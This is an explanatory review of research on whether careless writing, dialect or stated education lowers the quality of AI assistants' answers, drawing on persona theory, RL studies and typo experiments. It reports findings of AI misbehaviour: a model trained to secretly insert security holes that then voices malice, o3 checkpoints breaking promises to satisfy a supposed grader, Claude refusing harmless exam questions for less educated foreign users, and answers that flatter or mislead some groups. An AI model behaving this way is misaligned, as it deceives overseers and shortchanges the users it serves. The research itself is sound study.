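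An agent's mistake can also keep causing problems after it's removed from the agent's history. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that earlier experiments on this effect used invented histories and gave the model no environment to act in, so they couldn't test the record of an error separately from its consequences. If a coding agent deletes the wrong file, removing that step from its history doesn't bring the file back. The agent then has to work in a damaged project with no record of what went wrong, much like a model that has to finish a program around a bug it hasn't noticed.

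## What changes when the model is trained to be an assistant?

A base model has to infer from each prompt what sort of text comes next, and so what sort of person is likely to answer. For an assistant, post-training settles much of this in advance. The software ends the user's message with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and in the training examples the same knowledgeable, polite character always replies after that marker. A careless question should affect the answer less, because the marker gives the model better evidence about who is answering.

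### One answerer for every prompt

The example of careful and careless authors shows how much less. Suppose post-training raises the prior for careful authors from 0.3 to 0.98 and changes nothing else. Careful authors are still right 90% of the time and careless ones 50%, and a good or bad prompt still shifts the odds by a factor of four. After a good prompt, the weight on careful authors is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.98}{4 \times 0.98 + 1 \times 0.02} \approx 0.995$$

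and after a bad one it is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.98}{1 \times 0.98 + 4 \times 0.02} \approx 0.925$$

The chance of a right answer is about 89.8% after the good prompt and 87.0% after the bad one. The gap is about 3 percentage points, down from about 21 with the old prior.

Enough evidence can still overcome a high prior. Three independent signs of carelessness, each four times as likely to come from a careless author as from a careful one, would lower the weight on careful authors to 0.43 and the accuracy to about 67%. One typing error is much weaker evidence than that, but a long conversation full of mistakes might be strong enough.

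Post-training can also make the user's writing weaker evidence about the answer. On a message board, a badly spelled question is evidence about the people who reply there. In post-training, the same character answers both well-spelled and badly spelled questions. If a model learned this perfectly, the factor of four would become one, and the gap would disappear whatever the prior. The assistant's own earlier replies would still count as evidence, because the same character writes the next one.

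The numbers are invented, and nobody knows what prior a real assistant has. But the example shows that a model could remain a text predictor and still give nearly the same answer to good and bad prompts. So if spelling has only a weak effect on today's assistants, that would not show that they have stopped predicting text.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues call their more general version of this account the persona selection model. A persona is any character a model can simulate, such as a real person, a fictional robot or an anonymous forum user. The traits of one persona, "the Assistant", largely determine how the model behaves after it is trained to be an assistant.

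The theory predicts that training on a reply to a given input makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would reply that way. In the strictest version, training examples update the probabilities of different kinds of author by Bayes' rule, just as a prompt does, which is how a prior could move from 0.3 to 0.98. Marks and colleagues think this strict version goes beyond the evidence.

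In one of their examples, base models often write worse code than they could, as Codex did, but post-training makes good code the usual output. On this view, an assistant writes decent code after a sloppy request because its training has already supplied the evidence that a base model would need from the prompt.

The model still retains what it learned from bad authors, though. *how does reinforcement learning affect models* illustrates this with three imaginary personas, a rude Larry and a more helpful Bob and Alice. Training on examples of good replies makes the model less likely to write like Larry, but the right context might still lead it to do so.

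Much of the evidence for the theory comes from odd side effects of training. When researchers train a model to secretly add security holes to the code users ask for, it can also start to express a wish to harm people. This doesn't happen when the training prompts ask for insecure code. The replies are the same in both cases, but a programmer who writes insecure code on request is not showing malice. What the model learns from a text seems to depend on what the text implies about its author.

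This result is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. Most insecure code comes from people who don't know any better, so the theory would also have fitted a model that had merely become a worse programmer. Another example is stronger evidence. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were writing in the nineteenth century.

*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested the theory with fiction. After training on stories in which pairs of characters behaved in opposite ways, the assistant behaved like the character who resembled it more. This also happened when the test was a single question, though less often than in longer conversations. The same effect appeared in a base model, with characters set up by a few examples in the prompt.

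Even after this training, a user's messages can shift which character answers. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and others, who found a direction in models' internal numbers that runs from assistant-like characters to very different ones. The direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful humans. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, moved assistants away from their usual end of this direction, and they then behaved less like assistants. This result doesn't show that careless writing, such as bad spelling, has any such effect.

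The chat format also matters a lot. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the markers of a conversation. The model continued as if the sentence were part of a programmer's notebook file, filling in the technical details that usually come at the end of one instead of writing a poem. Post-training evidently leaves much of the text predictor intact, but users rarely see it because their software always adds the markers.

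Another of their experiments shows that post-training does more than determine which character the model writes as. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between two requests. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The Assistant would prefer the dice problem, but a neutral predictor would not favor heads for that reason. The model's base version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

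Marks and colleagues have two main doubts about their theory. The first is that post-training may give a model goals beyond writing plausible text, in which case the Assistant's character would explain only part of its behaviour. They point out that networks have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from a simulated character. The second doubt is that the theory may become less accurate as post-training grows. Their impression is that it predicted behaviour no worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they haven't measured this.

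### Does reinforcement learning leave text prediction behind?

Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, whether or not any author in the pretraining text would have written them. The opposing view is that enough reinforcement learning in effect shifts a model from predicting what would come next to producing whatever will earn a high score.

The best evidence for this comes from Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded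 honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

The early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On 14 coding tests, the models also became more likely to follow the grader's supposed preferences on harmless matters, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Their sensitivity to users' and developers' preferences, when the grader wasn't involved, changed comparatively little.

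A text predictor would use a misspelled request for a program as evidence about the kind of page it appears on, while a model that optimizes for a high score would use it as evidence about what the grader will accept. The tests a program must pass are the same however badly the user spells, so we would expect spelling to matter least to such a model for work that a machine can check. It might matter more for essays and advice, where the reward depends on somebody's opinion.

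Højmark and colleagues measured whose preference a model followed. They did not compare its accuracy after good and bad prompts, so their results don't test that prediction. The released o3 may behave differently from the versions they used, which came from a training run without safety training. Their method also relied on text prediction to some extent, because the models learned their beliefs about the grader from ordinary documents.

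The two views may be compatible. In *RL creates split personas*, Jan Betley argues that reinforcement learning makes the persona conditional on the context. If cheating earns a reward in complicated coding tasks, the model may learn to cheat in similar situations but stay honest in ordinary conversation. Reinforcement learning could then make a model more dependent on its prompt, but on different features. Whether a request looks like a training exercise might matter more than whether its writer seems uneducated. Betley presents no new experiments and calls the framework far from proven.

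*PerMix-RLVR* (2026) bears more directly on prompt quality. It compared how stable three families of models were when the prompt assigned them different personas. The Qwen3 models, whose training includes reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, were the most stable. Gemma 3, which was trained with a mixture of rewards, was slightly more stable than Llama 3, which had no training of this kind. The paper suggests that rewards for correct results favour a standard way of solving problems over the habits of a particular persona. This fits the idea that such training makes the quality of the answer depend less on the character in the prompt. But the three families differ in many other ways, any of which could have caused the result.

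### How ratings can create a new dependence

Post-training can weaken one kind of dependence on the prompt and create another. A model that infers what sort of person is *reading* can fit its answer to that person:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{u} P(u \mid q)\, P(a \mid q, u)$$

Here $u$ is a kind of user. The formula looks like the sum over hidden authors, but its last term is now the probability of giving the answer to that kind of user, which depends on what earned good ratings in training. In both cases a careless prompt changes the weights in the sum and therefore the answer, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart by looking only at prompts and answers.

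People seem to prefer answers written for their level of expertise. *ExPerT* (2026) asked 16 people to rate answers to questions they had sent in earlier about chemistry, computer science or business. Answers written for the level they stated had an average rating of 4.01, and answers written for the level a program predicted from their questions and typing averaged 3.98. Answers that ignored expertise were rated significantly lower than both. The raters were few and in their early twenties, but if raters in general share this preference, training on their ratings will reward a model for working out how much the user knows.

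Such training can affect correctness as well as level. Suppose that 60% of people who write carelessly believe a certain myth, compared with 20% of people who write carefully, and that raters approve of answers that agree with them. Repeating the myth to a careless writer gets approval 60% of the time, and correcting it only 40%. For a careful writer, correcting it gets approval 80% of the time. A model that has learned to maximise approval will therefore repeat the myth to careless writers and correct it for careful ones. In a test of accuracy, the model would seem to be imitating a careless author when given a careless prompt, even though it isn't.

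### Does an assistant write like its user?

Changes during training are easier to trace in a model's style than in its correctness. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) measured how closely models match the style of the people they talk to, using features such as reply length, the choice of common function words and the share of words repeated from the previous message. According to the summary of this work in *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026), models strongly match the style of human dialogues when completing them, but models trained to follow instructions do so less.

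Kou and colleagues then looked for the stage of training that causes the change. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English and rewrote each in several other ways, including with British spelling, in African American English, and in informal and formal styles. The content stayed the same. Ten families of open models, with every stage of their post-training public, answered the requests. The researchers ignored any wording a reply had copied from the request, and measured matching by a ratio:

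$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{difference between the replies}}{\text{difference between the requests}}$$

Each difference is the change in how often features such as British spellings appear between the two versions of a request. A ratio of 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means that the user's style has no effect. This table gives the ratio as a percentage for some of the models, before and after post-training.

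| Model | British spelling, base | British spelling, after | Informal style, base | Informal style, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 12.4 | 6.1 | 9.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.6 | 4.7 | 4.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 22.0 | 7.0 | 38.5 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 17.9 | 4.5 | 13.1 | 0.2 |
| Zephyr-7B | 19.3 | 6.6 | 42.2 | 1.3 |

After assistant training, all 17 models in the full comparison matched informal style less, and 16 matched British spelling less. The figures for the base models need some caution because they depend on how the request is formatted. For the base version of OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for informal style was 41% in chat format but 2% in the main comparison. The evidence is firmer for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. This stage reduced informal matching in all ten families when the chat format was the same before and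 after.

These results distinguish text prediction from learned adaptation. A base model has never been rewarded for pleasing anyone, so text prediction is the natural explanation when it answers informal requests informally. If assistants' informality came mainly from learned adaptation, it should grow during post-training, but it shrinks almost to nothing. The ability to match the user's language remains, though. When asked to reply in the user's variety, OLMo-2-7B used features of African American English at 57% of their rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default.

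Formal style is the exception, since the ratio for formal requests to OLMo-2-7B was still 14% after preference training. A person who writes formally may therefore still get a more formal answer, perhaps because the matching survived from pretraining or because raters liked it. Five deployed chatbots also partly matched British spelling (9% to 21%) and Nigerian Pidgin (12% to 50%), but hardly matched informal style (no more than 5%). Anthropic advises that a prompt with less formatting can get an answer with less formatting, which depends on some matching surviving in current models.

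Uniform replies can also hide a preference. Kou and colleagues compared how preference training changed the probability of two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety of English and one in standard English. After adjusting for how likely each reply was before training, they found that the training favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten model families. The base models' replies already showed a similar order of prestige. Post-training reduced the matching but did not remove the ranking that came from the text.

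The same paper shows that rewarding a model for matching the user's dialect can produce matching where there was almost none. The researchers repeated the preference training of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, with extra pairs in which the better reply used the user's dialect. Adding up to 20,000 pairs, or 14% of the data, had no detectable effect on dialect features that the extra pairs didn't contain. With 60,000, or 33%, matching of those features rose in all four runs, by about four percentage points on average. The model also began to use dialect with people who had written in standard English, but using pairs that also penalised this avoided the problem. The training took far more dialect examples than ordinary preference data contains. In two public collections, fewer than 1% of the prompts showed signs of dialect.

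### The same question from different people

None of this shows whether a model's factual answers change with the user. An experimenter can test this by keeping the question fixed and changing only the description of the person asking. Perez and others did this in 2022 with users who described themselves as very educated or very uneducated, and found that models endorsed more misconceptions for users who said they were uneducated. They used only TruthfulQA and models that were not public, and reported no scores for questions without a description.

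Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user introductions before the multiple-choice version of the TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. The supposed users included Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston; Jimmy, a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'"; and Alexei, from a small Russian village, who writes in broken English. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B all did significantly worse on TruthfulQA for the less educated users than with no introduction.

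These introductions differ in spelling and grammar as well as education. In a further test, Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore wrote pairs with very similar language and the same hobbies, and changed only the level of education. These are the percentages of SciQ questions the models answered correctly:

| Model | No introduction | US, educated | Iran, educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
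|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |

The three models behave differently. GPT-4 shows no significant effect here, which suggests that the broken English or the stereotypes in the first set of introductions caused some of the earlier losses. However, GPT-4 did lose two to three points on SciQ with another set of less educated users. Llama 3 did much worse after every introduction, including the educated American's, so its losses can't be a response to low education. The extra text itself may have lowered the small model's accuracy. On TruthfulQA, however, Llama 3 did better with introductions, and best for the less educated Iranian.

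Claude's result stands out because low education lowered its accuracy by about two points for the American user but by more than 25 for the Iranian user. Part of the drop came from refusals, which counted as incorrect. In the main experiment, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when the user gave no introduction.

The wording of Claude's replies gives better evidence about the cause than the scores do. Some replies addressed the user as another person and withheld the answer. Claude told a less educated Russian villager that it wasn't comfortable discussing bombs, and suggested talking about fishing or folk music instead. When the same exam question came with no introduction from the user, Claude correctly answered that nuclear bombs release a larger share of their energy as heat. This looks like a bad kind of adaptation, in which the model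 has learned to be cautious with certain readers. A text predictor that had mistaken the villager for the author wouldn't be expected to suggest that he change the subject.

Other replies were written in the asker's own voice. One reply to a question about investment was "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." Asked about amniotic eggs, Claude wrote that "this ol' boy's expertise lies more in automotive repair and wood whittlin'", the hobbies in Jimmy's introduction. An assistant that adapts to its reader might use shorter words, but it has no reason to claim the reader's hobbies and ignorance as its own. Text prediction easily explains these replies, because the prompt began with a first-person text by a man with little schooling and Claude continued it in character.

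So one assistant showed both kinds of behaviour in the same experiment, and we can't tell from the overall accuracy figures how much each contributed. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest biases in the training text as one cause and ratings as another, since raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

Claude's accuracy varied with the user's nationality even among highly educated users. Given introductions adapted from those of real doctoral students, it scored 82.2% on TruthfulQA for a Chinese man and 72.3% for an Iranian woman, compared with 78.2% when no user was described. These users had the same level of education, so simplifying answers for less educated people can't explain the difference. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between countries in this test. All three models are now old, and people seldom describe themselves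 before asking a question, although assistants that remember earlier conversations can already have similar information.

### Can a model tell how educated its user is?

To adapt to a reader, a model needs some internal estimate of who the reader is. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for one in Llama 2 Chat, a 13-billion-parameter assistant. They used 4,500 conversations in which language models played users with some schooling, a high-school education or a college education. Linear probes on the assistant's internal numbers could then identify the user's level of education in new conversations of this kind with up to 96% accuracy.

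A model that plays an uneducated person may exaggerate, so real users are a harder test. When 19 people talked to the system, its estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average after six turns. Its accuracy on education means little, though, because all 19 had at least a college degree, and a system that always guessed "college" would always have been right.

The researchers also changed the estimate to see whether it affected the answers. As the assistant answered 30 questions, they shifted its internal numbers towards those for a user with a college education or for one with little schooling. GPT-4 then matched the two answers to each question with the two types of user, and got all 30 pairs right. The estimate therefore influences what the assistant writes, but the test measured only whether an answer suited a type of user.

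Another of their examples does involve a fact. The assistant at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. It would be sensible to recommend the cheaper route to someone with little money, but denying that the other route exists is an error that the user would have no way to notice.

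*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* found a similar effect with a direction for expertise in three small assistants, two from the Gemma 2 family and Llama 3 8B. Pushing their internal numbers towards expertise raised the reading level of their answers, and pushing the other way lowered it. A similar push produced more wins in Karvonen's chess experiment, but this experiment measured only reading level, so the answers may have sounded more learned without being more accurate.

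It's also unclear whether such a direction represents the reader or the writer. Andreas's small network, which had no post-training, also encoded who had written its text, and Llama 2's base version may contain much the same estimate of a user's education as the chat version. Applying the same probes and pushes to both versions, using questions that have right and wrong answers, could distinguish these explanations. If pushing towards little schooling made the base model's answers less accurate but only made the assistant's answers simpler, post-training would have turned an estimate of the writer's education into an estimate of the reader's.

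## How much does a user's writing affect assistants' answers now?

In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) examined a million conversations with Claude from one week in November 2025. Claude estimated the education level of the prompts and replies, in years of schooling. The average levels for prompts and replies had a correlation of 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across 50 US states. Appel and colleagues took this to suggest that the way people prompt Claude determines how effective it can be.

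The correlation can't support that conclusion, because it was measured across places rather than individual prompts, and it concerns the answers' reading level rather than their correctness. Experiments that reword a request without changing its meaning give better evidence, and most of them find much smaller effects.

### Why averages over countries can mislead

Averaging removes most of the differences between individual conversations and keeps whatever the conversations in one place have in common. Suppose that the typical level of prompts and replies varies between countries with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 year of schooling, because people in some countries use Claude more for programming. Within each country, prompts and replies vary around that level with a standard deviation of 4 years. They vary independently, so a user's wording has no effect on the reply. The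 correlation between individual prompts and replies is then the variance they share divided by the total variance:

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 4^2} \approx 0.06$$

Averaging over 200 conversations divides the variance within a country by 200. The correlation between the averages is

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 4^2/200} \approx 0.93$$

The report's charts include countries with as few as 200 conversations. A correlation as high as the one in the report could therefore occur even if rewording a prompt never changed the reply.

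Differences in tasks could easily produce this pattern. For software development and debugging, prompts and replies both required 13.8 years of schooling on average. For everyday personal matters, prompts required 9.1 years and replies 9.4. A question about a database needs technical terms, and so does the answer, however well the user writes. Claude also estimated both levels from the same conversations, so if it overestimated the schooling a topic requires, it would probably do so for both.

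Assistants probably do match their users' writing style to some extent. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, the models adjusted their style to users more than users adjusted theirs to the models. But when Kou and colleagues kept the content of requests the same, informal wording had almost no effect on the style of assistants' replies.

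Appel and colleagues also had Claude judge whether it had completed each task successfully. Success rates were lower in countries with more sophisticated prompts but higher in US states with them. The relationship among states was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for income, type of use and other factors. Across types of task, the success rate fell from 70% where the prompts required less than a high-school education to 66% where they required a college education.

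Appel and colleagues suggest that educated populations may attempt harder tasks. If so, the lower success rates don't show that sophisticated wording does harm, and it may even help. Users may also avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail.

A later report by Anthropic, with data from February 2026, compared users who had similar tasks. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The difference was about 3 points within the same narrow type of task, and about 4 after the researchers also controlled for the model, type of use and country. The experienced users' prompts required about 6% more schooling.

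Better prompts might explain the difference, but experienced users also went back and forth with Claude more often, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it within six months. Measuring the effect of wording requires changing the prompt's wording while keeping everything else the same.

### The same request in better and worse English

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens attempted this in *Lost in Translation*. They started with real requests for help with writing, such as editing a text, drafting a message or inventing a story. A language model then translated the Chinese requests into English at a chosen level, from 1 to 4, on each of five dimensions:

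| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Content | Relevance and development of ideas |
| Organisation | Logical order, coherence and paragraphs |
| Vocabulary | Range and choice of words |
| Language use | Grammar and sentence construction |
| Mechanics | Spelling, punctuation, capitals and formatting |

This produced 190,911 English prompts. One of the least fluent began "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". In a better version, the friend "is going to introduce Chinese cuisine to classmates". Both prompts then asked for a reply of about 120 words recommending a dish.

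The researchers gave the same 5,000 prompts to 34 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. Another model scored the answers from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). It judged each answer against a good translation of the original request, so an answer couldn't get a lower score just because the prompt looked bad.

A one-point rise in one dimension of the user's writing was associated with an answer that scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher in quality. Content and mechanics had larger effects than vocabulary and language use. The researchers left organisation out of this analysis because its scores were too closely related to the other scores to separate its effect.

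Each dimension has a small effect, but the combined effect could be larger. If the effects add, improving a prompt from the lowest level to the highest on all four dimensions would add roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points, which could turn a poor answer into an average one. Few users write at the lowest level on all four, though, and improving by one level on each would add about 0.3 to 0.5 points.

For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size went with a rise of about 0.21 points. This comparison makes the effect of fluency seem larger than it is. The analysis compared models from the same family and adjusted for answer length, so it excludes what a larger model gains by writing more. It also doesn't measure gains from better training, which can make a new model much stronger than an old one of the same size.

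The test covered only the first reply. A user who gets a weak draft can ask for changes, so the difference might be smaller by the end of a conversation. The researchers reply that having to make this extra effort is itself a disadvantage for less fluent users.

### Which of these results are reliable?

The study used language models both to write the prompts and to score the results. The researchers tested the model that scored fluency on 656 texts by learners of English, and its average scores correlated at only 0.47 with the writers' known proficiency levels. The scores from the model that rated answer quality correlated at 0.55 with the average scores two people gave to 100 answers. Random mistakes in the fluency scores would make the effects look smaller than they are, but a scoring bias toward elaborate prose could make them look larger. The model that rated answer quality, Qwen3.8-27B,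 was also one of the 34 models tested.

The content dimension reflects a prompt's ideas as well as its English. At the lowest level, the translator was told to make the ideas "vague, off-topic, or insufficient to evaluate". People who checked 100 of the translations gave them an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, so most but not all of the information survived. If a prompt omitted a detail and the judge marked the answer against the full request, the lower score would support the information explanation.

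*Lost in Translation* also reports that prompts with better content, organisation and vocabulary tended to get replies that scored higher on those same qualities. But a grammar and spelling checker found few extra errors in replies to badly written prompts.

The result about errors comes from all 34 models, but the result about content, organisation and vocabulary comes from only three: Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The second analysis also did not adjust for the type of task. A request for a business report probably uses a wider vocabulary than a request for a joke, and the reply probably does too. Differences in tasks could therefore produce some of the apparent copying, as they could in the comparison between countries.

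The paper concludes that surface mistakes contribute less to the gap in answer quality than vocabulary and organisation do. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures, in which mechanics (including spelling and punctuation) had one of the two largest effects on quality and vocabulary had one of the two smallest. The conclusion would better fit the result about copying, but spelling mistakes in a prompt can make the reply worse even if the reply contains none, for example if the model misreads what the user wants.

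In a comparison of pairs of similar requests, again on only three models, better language use was unexpectedly associated with lower quality, and better grammar and mechanics with less proficient writing in the replies. These results do not establish that bad grammar helps, because prompts that score well on one dimension usually score well on the others. A statistical model can then easily overestimate the effect of one dimension and offset the error with a negative estimate for another. The overall advantage of fluent prompts is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the dimensions.

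### How much harm do typing errors do?

Typing errors are easier to study, because an experimenter can add them to a question that has a known answer. *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four assistants this way, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. One program imitated keyboard errors by inserting, removing, replacing or swapping characters at three rates. Another rewrote the questions as beginners in English with eight different first languages might write them.

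The table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. The last column is the average over the eight first languages.

| Model | Clean English | Low rate of typos | Moderate | Severe | Beginner's English, no typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 83.9 | 80.8 | 70.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 83.6 | 81.6 | 80.4 | 77.3 | 67.2 |
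| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.2 | 68.6 | 65.6 | 62.6 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 69.2 | 58.7 | 54.0 | 50.1 | 48.6 |

At the low rate, typos lowered GPT-5.2's score by less than one percentage point, which could be chance because the models picked tokens with some randomness. Severe typos lowered it by about five points, but few people write that badly. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) give an example of heavy errors. They altered up to half of the words in exam questions, which produced phrases like "slmeone concludes that zomeone couldn't have done something baf".

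The effect of typos depends on the task. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, severe typos lowered the strongest models' scores by about 5 to 7 points and the weaker models' scores by 18 or 19. On AlpacaFarm, where a judge chooses between a model's answer to an open-ended request and a reference answer, GPT-5.2 won 92.2% of the time with clean prompts and 91.4% with severe typos.

GPT-5.2 lost the most on IFEval, which tests whether a reply follows exact instructions, falling from 78.4% to 52.9%. Kodavali and Singh quote an instruction from this test that asks for exactly two responses, separated by six asterisks. A reader can usually guess a misspelled word from the rest of the sentence, but can't recover an exact number, symbol or keyword if a typo has changed it, so some of this loss is probably due to missing information. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 19 points on this test and the two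 small models lost 13 and 18, so the stronger models had no clear advantage here.

### Errors in the instruction alone

Users often make mistakes in a short instruction when the material they supply with it is well written. Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* They added errors to four translation prompts but left the language names and the text to translate unchanged. Six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, translated 500 passages for each of three language pairs.

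The researchers then calculated the correlation between a prompt's similarity to the original and the quality score of the translation. A high value means that quality fell regularly as the errors increased:

| Type of error | Example | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | "Reaajaky fgo trormm" | 0.77 |
| Spelling by sound | "Tranzlate thees from" | 0.75 |
| Common misspellings | "Trranslate ti from" | 0.49 |
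| Casual wording | "version of this pls" | 0.44 |
| Learners' phrasing | "You translate this text to" | 0.18 |

Spelling mattered more than phrasing, and one of the four prompts did better with learners' phrasing than in its original form. But these correlations measure how regularly quality fell, not how far. The choice between the four original prompts affected quality more than most realistic errors. So a user could write a prompt without errors and still get a worse answer than someone who made a few mistakes in a better prompt.

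The researchers read a sample of the translations and found that each model's output was fairly stable whatever the errors in the prompt. Low scores mostly came from extra text, which the automatic score penalised. The models announced the translation, repeated the original sentence or explained their choice of words. A person could ignore this text, but a program that expects only a translation could not. OpenAI's model was the exception, because its lower scores were more likely to reflect worse translations.

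Even prompts that a person couldn't read often led to a valid translation. The model still had the names of two languages and a sentence in one of them, which is a strong hint about what the user wants. This fits the information explanation. So does the researchers' finding that errors did less harm in short prompts than in long ones, since in a long prompt they can hide additional requirements, such as a ban on extra text.

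The result for random characters is only weak evidence for input damage over text prediction. Random characters are harder to process than realistic misspellings and are weaker evidence of a careless writer, so input damage would explain why they did more harm. But the researchers tried random errors at rates up to 100% and common misspellings only up to 40%, and a wider range of errors tends to produce a higher correlation even if each error does the same harm. Spelling by sound, which is a realistic kind of mistake, also had nearly as high a correlation as random characters.

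### Do non-native speakers get worse answers?

In Liu and colleagues' test, beginner's English lowered GPT-5.2's MMLU score by about 15 points, three times as much as severe typos did. With both problems together, the score fell to about 66%. On the school maths problems, beginner's English lowered the models' scores by roughly 20 points. If these figures applied to real users, a person with weak English would get much worse answers from a strong assistant.

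People's own writing had a much smaller effect. For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2024) collected 12,519 prompts from 124 native and non-native speakers. They gave each person a task and the answer the prompt should lead to, and the person wrote the prompt, so each item had many versions with the same right answer.

On tasks with an objectively right answer, GPT-4o correctly answered 94% of prompts from native English speakers and 93% of those from non-native speakers. The gap was two points between native speakers from countries such as the US and the UK and everyone else. Claude 3 Sonnet and a small Qwen model also did significantly better for native speakers, but by about a point at most. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku showed no significant difference.

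On other tasks, the models did better with non-native speakers' writing. GPT-4o inferred the correct rating from 84% of food reviews by non-native speakers and 77% of those by native speakers. It tended to overestimate native speakers' ratings, which may reflect cultural differences in how people express opinions.

Non-native speakers also scored slightly higher when the models wrote longer texts, but the score measured how similar the reply was to what the same model had written for the original prompt, not its quality. In the paraphrasing task, non-native speakers mostly replaced words with synonyms and kept the original sentence structure, while native speakers reworded more freely. A prompt that is closer to the original will tend to get a more similar reply.

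The gap between one point and 15 has at least two possible causes. Most of the people in Reusens and colleagues' study reported an advanced level of English, whereas Liu and colleagues imitated beginners. Liu and colleagues also relied on a program to rewrite the questions without changing their meaning, and it may have removed information. Many exam questions in law or medicine depend on a single technical term, which the program might have replaced with a vaguer one to imitate a beginner's vocabulary.

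The pattern of losses also suggests that information went missing from the questions. Severe typos lowered Llama-3-8B's score by about four times as many points as GPT-5.2's, so the stronger model was much better at reading damaged text. But beginner's English led to a drop of 15 points for GPT-5.2 and 13 for Qwen2.5-7B, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Even a capable model can't recover the information needed to answer a question if the question no longer contains it.

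Reusens and colleagues also told the models whether the writer was a native speaker, and this sometimes had a far larger effect than the writing itself. With this information, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy for non-native speakers fell from 87% to 63%, and it answered several questions in languages such as Spanish and Indonesian.

### Typos and tone in medical messages

A small change in wording could matter more in medicine, where wrong advice to stay at home can be dangerous. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed details of patients' messages that shouldn't affect the advice. They added typos, extra spaces or exclamation marks, put the text in capitals or lower case, made the tone uncertain or dramatic, and swapped or removed the patient's gender. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model called Palmyra-Med.

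For the first test, Gourabathina and colleagues used 208 questions from a set about cancer patients and a medical forum on Reddit. A program recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home. The models sometimes changed their advice even when the message stayed the same, so the researchers subtracted this variation.

Typos changed the advice about managing at home in an extra 7% of cases, and a dramatic tone changed it in an extra 13%. Mistaken advice to stay at home became 1.8 percentage points more common with typos, 4.6 with lower case and 5.9 with a dramatic tone. Tone did more harm than spelling, but it is harder to change on its own. Llama-3-8B wrote the dramatic versions, which were 10% to 15% longer than the originals, and stronger words for pain may give a doctor different information about it.

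In the second test, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases from medical exams and dermatology. Typos lowered their accuracy by about 7%, which seems a lot for a change that leaves the symptoms intact. But nearly every change had a similar effect:

| Change to the case | Change in diagnostic accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Extra spaces | −8.7 |
| Gender removed | −8.5 |
| All capitals | −8.0 |
| Gender swapped | −7.7 |
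| All lower case | −7.7 |
| Typos | −7.0 |
| Exclamation marks | −5.2 |

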